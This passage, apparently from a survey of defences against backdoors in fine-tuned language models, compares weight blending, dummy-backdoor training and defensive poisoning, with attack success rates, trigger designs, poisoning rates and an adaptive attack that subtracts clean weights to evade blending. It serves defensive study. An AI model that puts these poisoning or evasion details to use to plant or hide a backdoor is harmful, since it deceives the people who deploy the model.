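Ordinary fine-tuning left most of these backdoors almost intact, but blending nearly removed them. Some of the remaining attack success rate may be ordinary error, which was about 2–3% for a clean LLaMA model in Huang and colleagues' Emotion tests.

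Blending accounted for most of the drop in ASR. On Emotion with Llama 2, blending alone lowered ASR to 12.9%, while the definitions alone left it at 98.2%. Using both lowered it to 3.1%.

The defence doesn't look for words, and it also weakened the attack by Hao and colleagues, which uses pairs of conversation topics as triggers. ASR fell from 65% to 9.5% on GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% on Llama 2, and from 75% to 16% on DeepSeek-R1.

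To test an attacker who knows the defence, the researchers subtracted a clean model's weights from the backdoored model's before releasing it, which should partly cancel the later blending. After the defence, this adapted attack's ASR on Emotion ranged from 8.6% to 15.3% across five models. The highest was on Llama 2, where it was about five times the original attack's ASR after the same defence. The paper describes the LLaMA result as a fall from 99.7% to 8.59%, but 99.7% is the original attack's ASR before the defence, and the adapted attack started at 70.7%.

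Because the user applies the defence to every model, the concern is harm to clean models rather than false alarms in the usual sense. The defence did hardly any harm. Clean accuracy on Emotion rose from 92.4% to 92.7% for one clean model and fell from 91.6% to 91.0% for another.

Many people who download a finished model don't have its training data. They could collect other clean examples for the same task, but the tests don't show how well that would work.

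### Planting a backdoor to remove another

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains it away. The defender first teaches the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain this word, and then to refuse such requests. This should also weaken the unknown backdoor if the two share some internal mechanisms.

There is some evidence that different backdoors share mechanisms. Researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes from different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6–0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

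One test used a trigger with two parts, "2024" and a long random string, placed separately in the prompt. The table shows the trigger's attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defender used training to remove the known backdoor.

| Model | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.66% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.49% | 1.01% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.32% | 0.00% |

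The drop is clear, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* doesn't report how the models respond to each part alone. In other experiments in the study, the same random string was the whole trigger. These models may have learned to respond mainly to the string, and if so, the test is weak evidence about how the defence handles real combinations.

The method also worked when the trigger was a style produced by a language model. For prompts that GPT-2 had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, it lowered ASR on Llama from 92.93% to 7.07%. Ordinary training on refusals lowered it only to 87.88%. Helpfulness scores didn't fall, so the model had not learned to refuse everything.

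The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the known backdoor inserted insults and the unknown one produced harmful answers, removing the known backdoor barely affected the unknown one. The study doesn't test an attacker who adapts to the method.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that is meant to work without knowing the attacker's goal. The defender adds four rare strings, such as "mn" and "bb", to the training data and pairs each with its own sequence of random words. The model should then learn a shared response to triggers in general. Further training on 128 clean examples, with and without the strings, teaches it to ignore them.

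They did not test combinations of trigger words, but one of their triggers was text rewritten by GPT-4o, which had no fixed trigger word. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Model and attacker's output | ASR without defence | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 87.0% | 50.5% | 2.3% |
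| Qwen3 8B, insults | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, refusals | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same 128 examples removed most of this backdoor in three of the four cases, so only the second row is strong evidence for the new method. In that row, the backdoored model followed 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for a clean model, probably because many ordinary instructions resembled GPT-4o's style closely enough to set off the refusals. An attacker would struggle to hide such a backdoor even without a defence.

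The number of planted strings also matters. On a smaller Qwen3 model, four strings cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every trigger tested, but six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many strings teach the model to react to anything unusual. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't easily test which number works.

### The methods side by side

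In the table below, "original model" means the model before the suspect fine-tuning, and "informed attacker" means an attacker who knows the defence and tries to evade it.

| Method | Needs the original model | Needs training data | Tests on combination triggers | Tests on generated sentences | Tests against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE (Zeng and colleagues) | No | No, only texts related to the task | Not in the main tests | Yes | Yes, it held up |
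| *LoRAScan* | Yes, with the adapter kept separate | No, only 40 clean prompts | Yes, at least 92% rejected | No | No |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | Yes, and several clean fine-tuned models | No | Only two-word phrases with decoys | No | Yes, it failed |
| *Lethe* | Yes | Yes, about 10%, all clean | Yes, ASR of 1.2–6.6% afterwards | No | Yes, ASR of 8.6–15.3% afterwards |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | No, if the model is already trained | Examples of the attacker's goal | Yes, but not each part alone | Only rewritten prompts | No |
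| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Yes, the defender trains it | Yes, including 128 clean examples | No | Only rewritten prompts | No |
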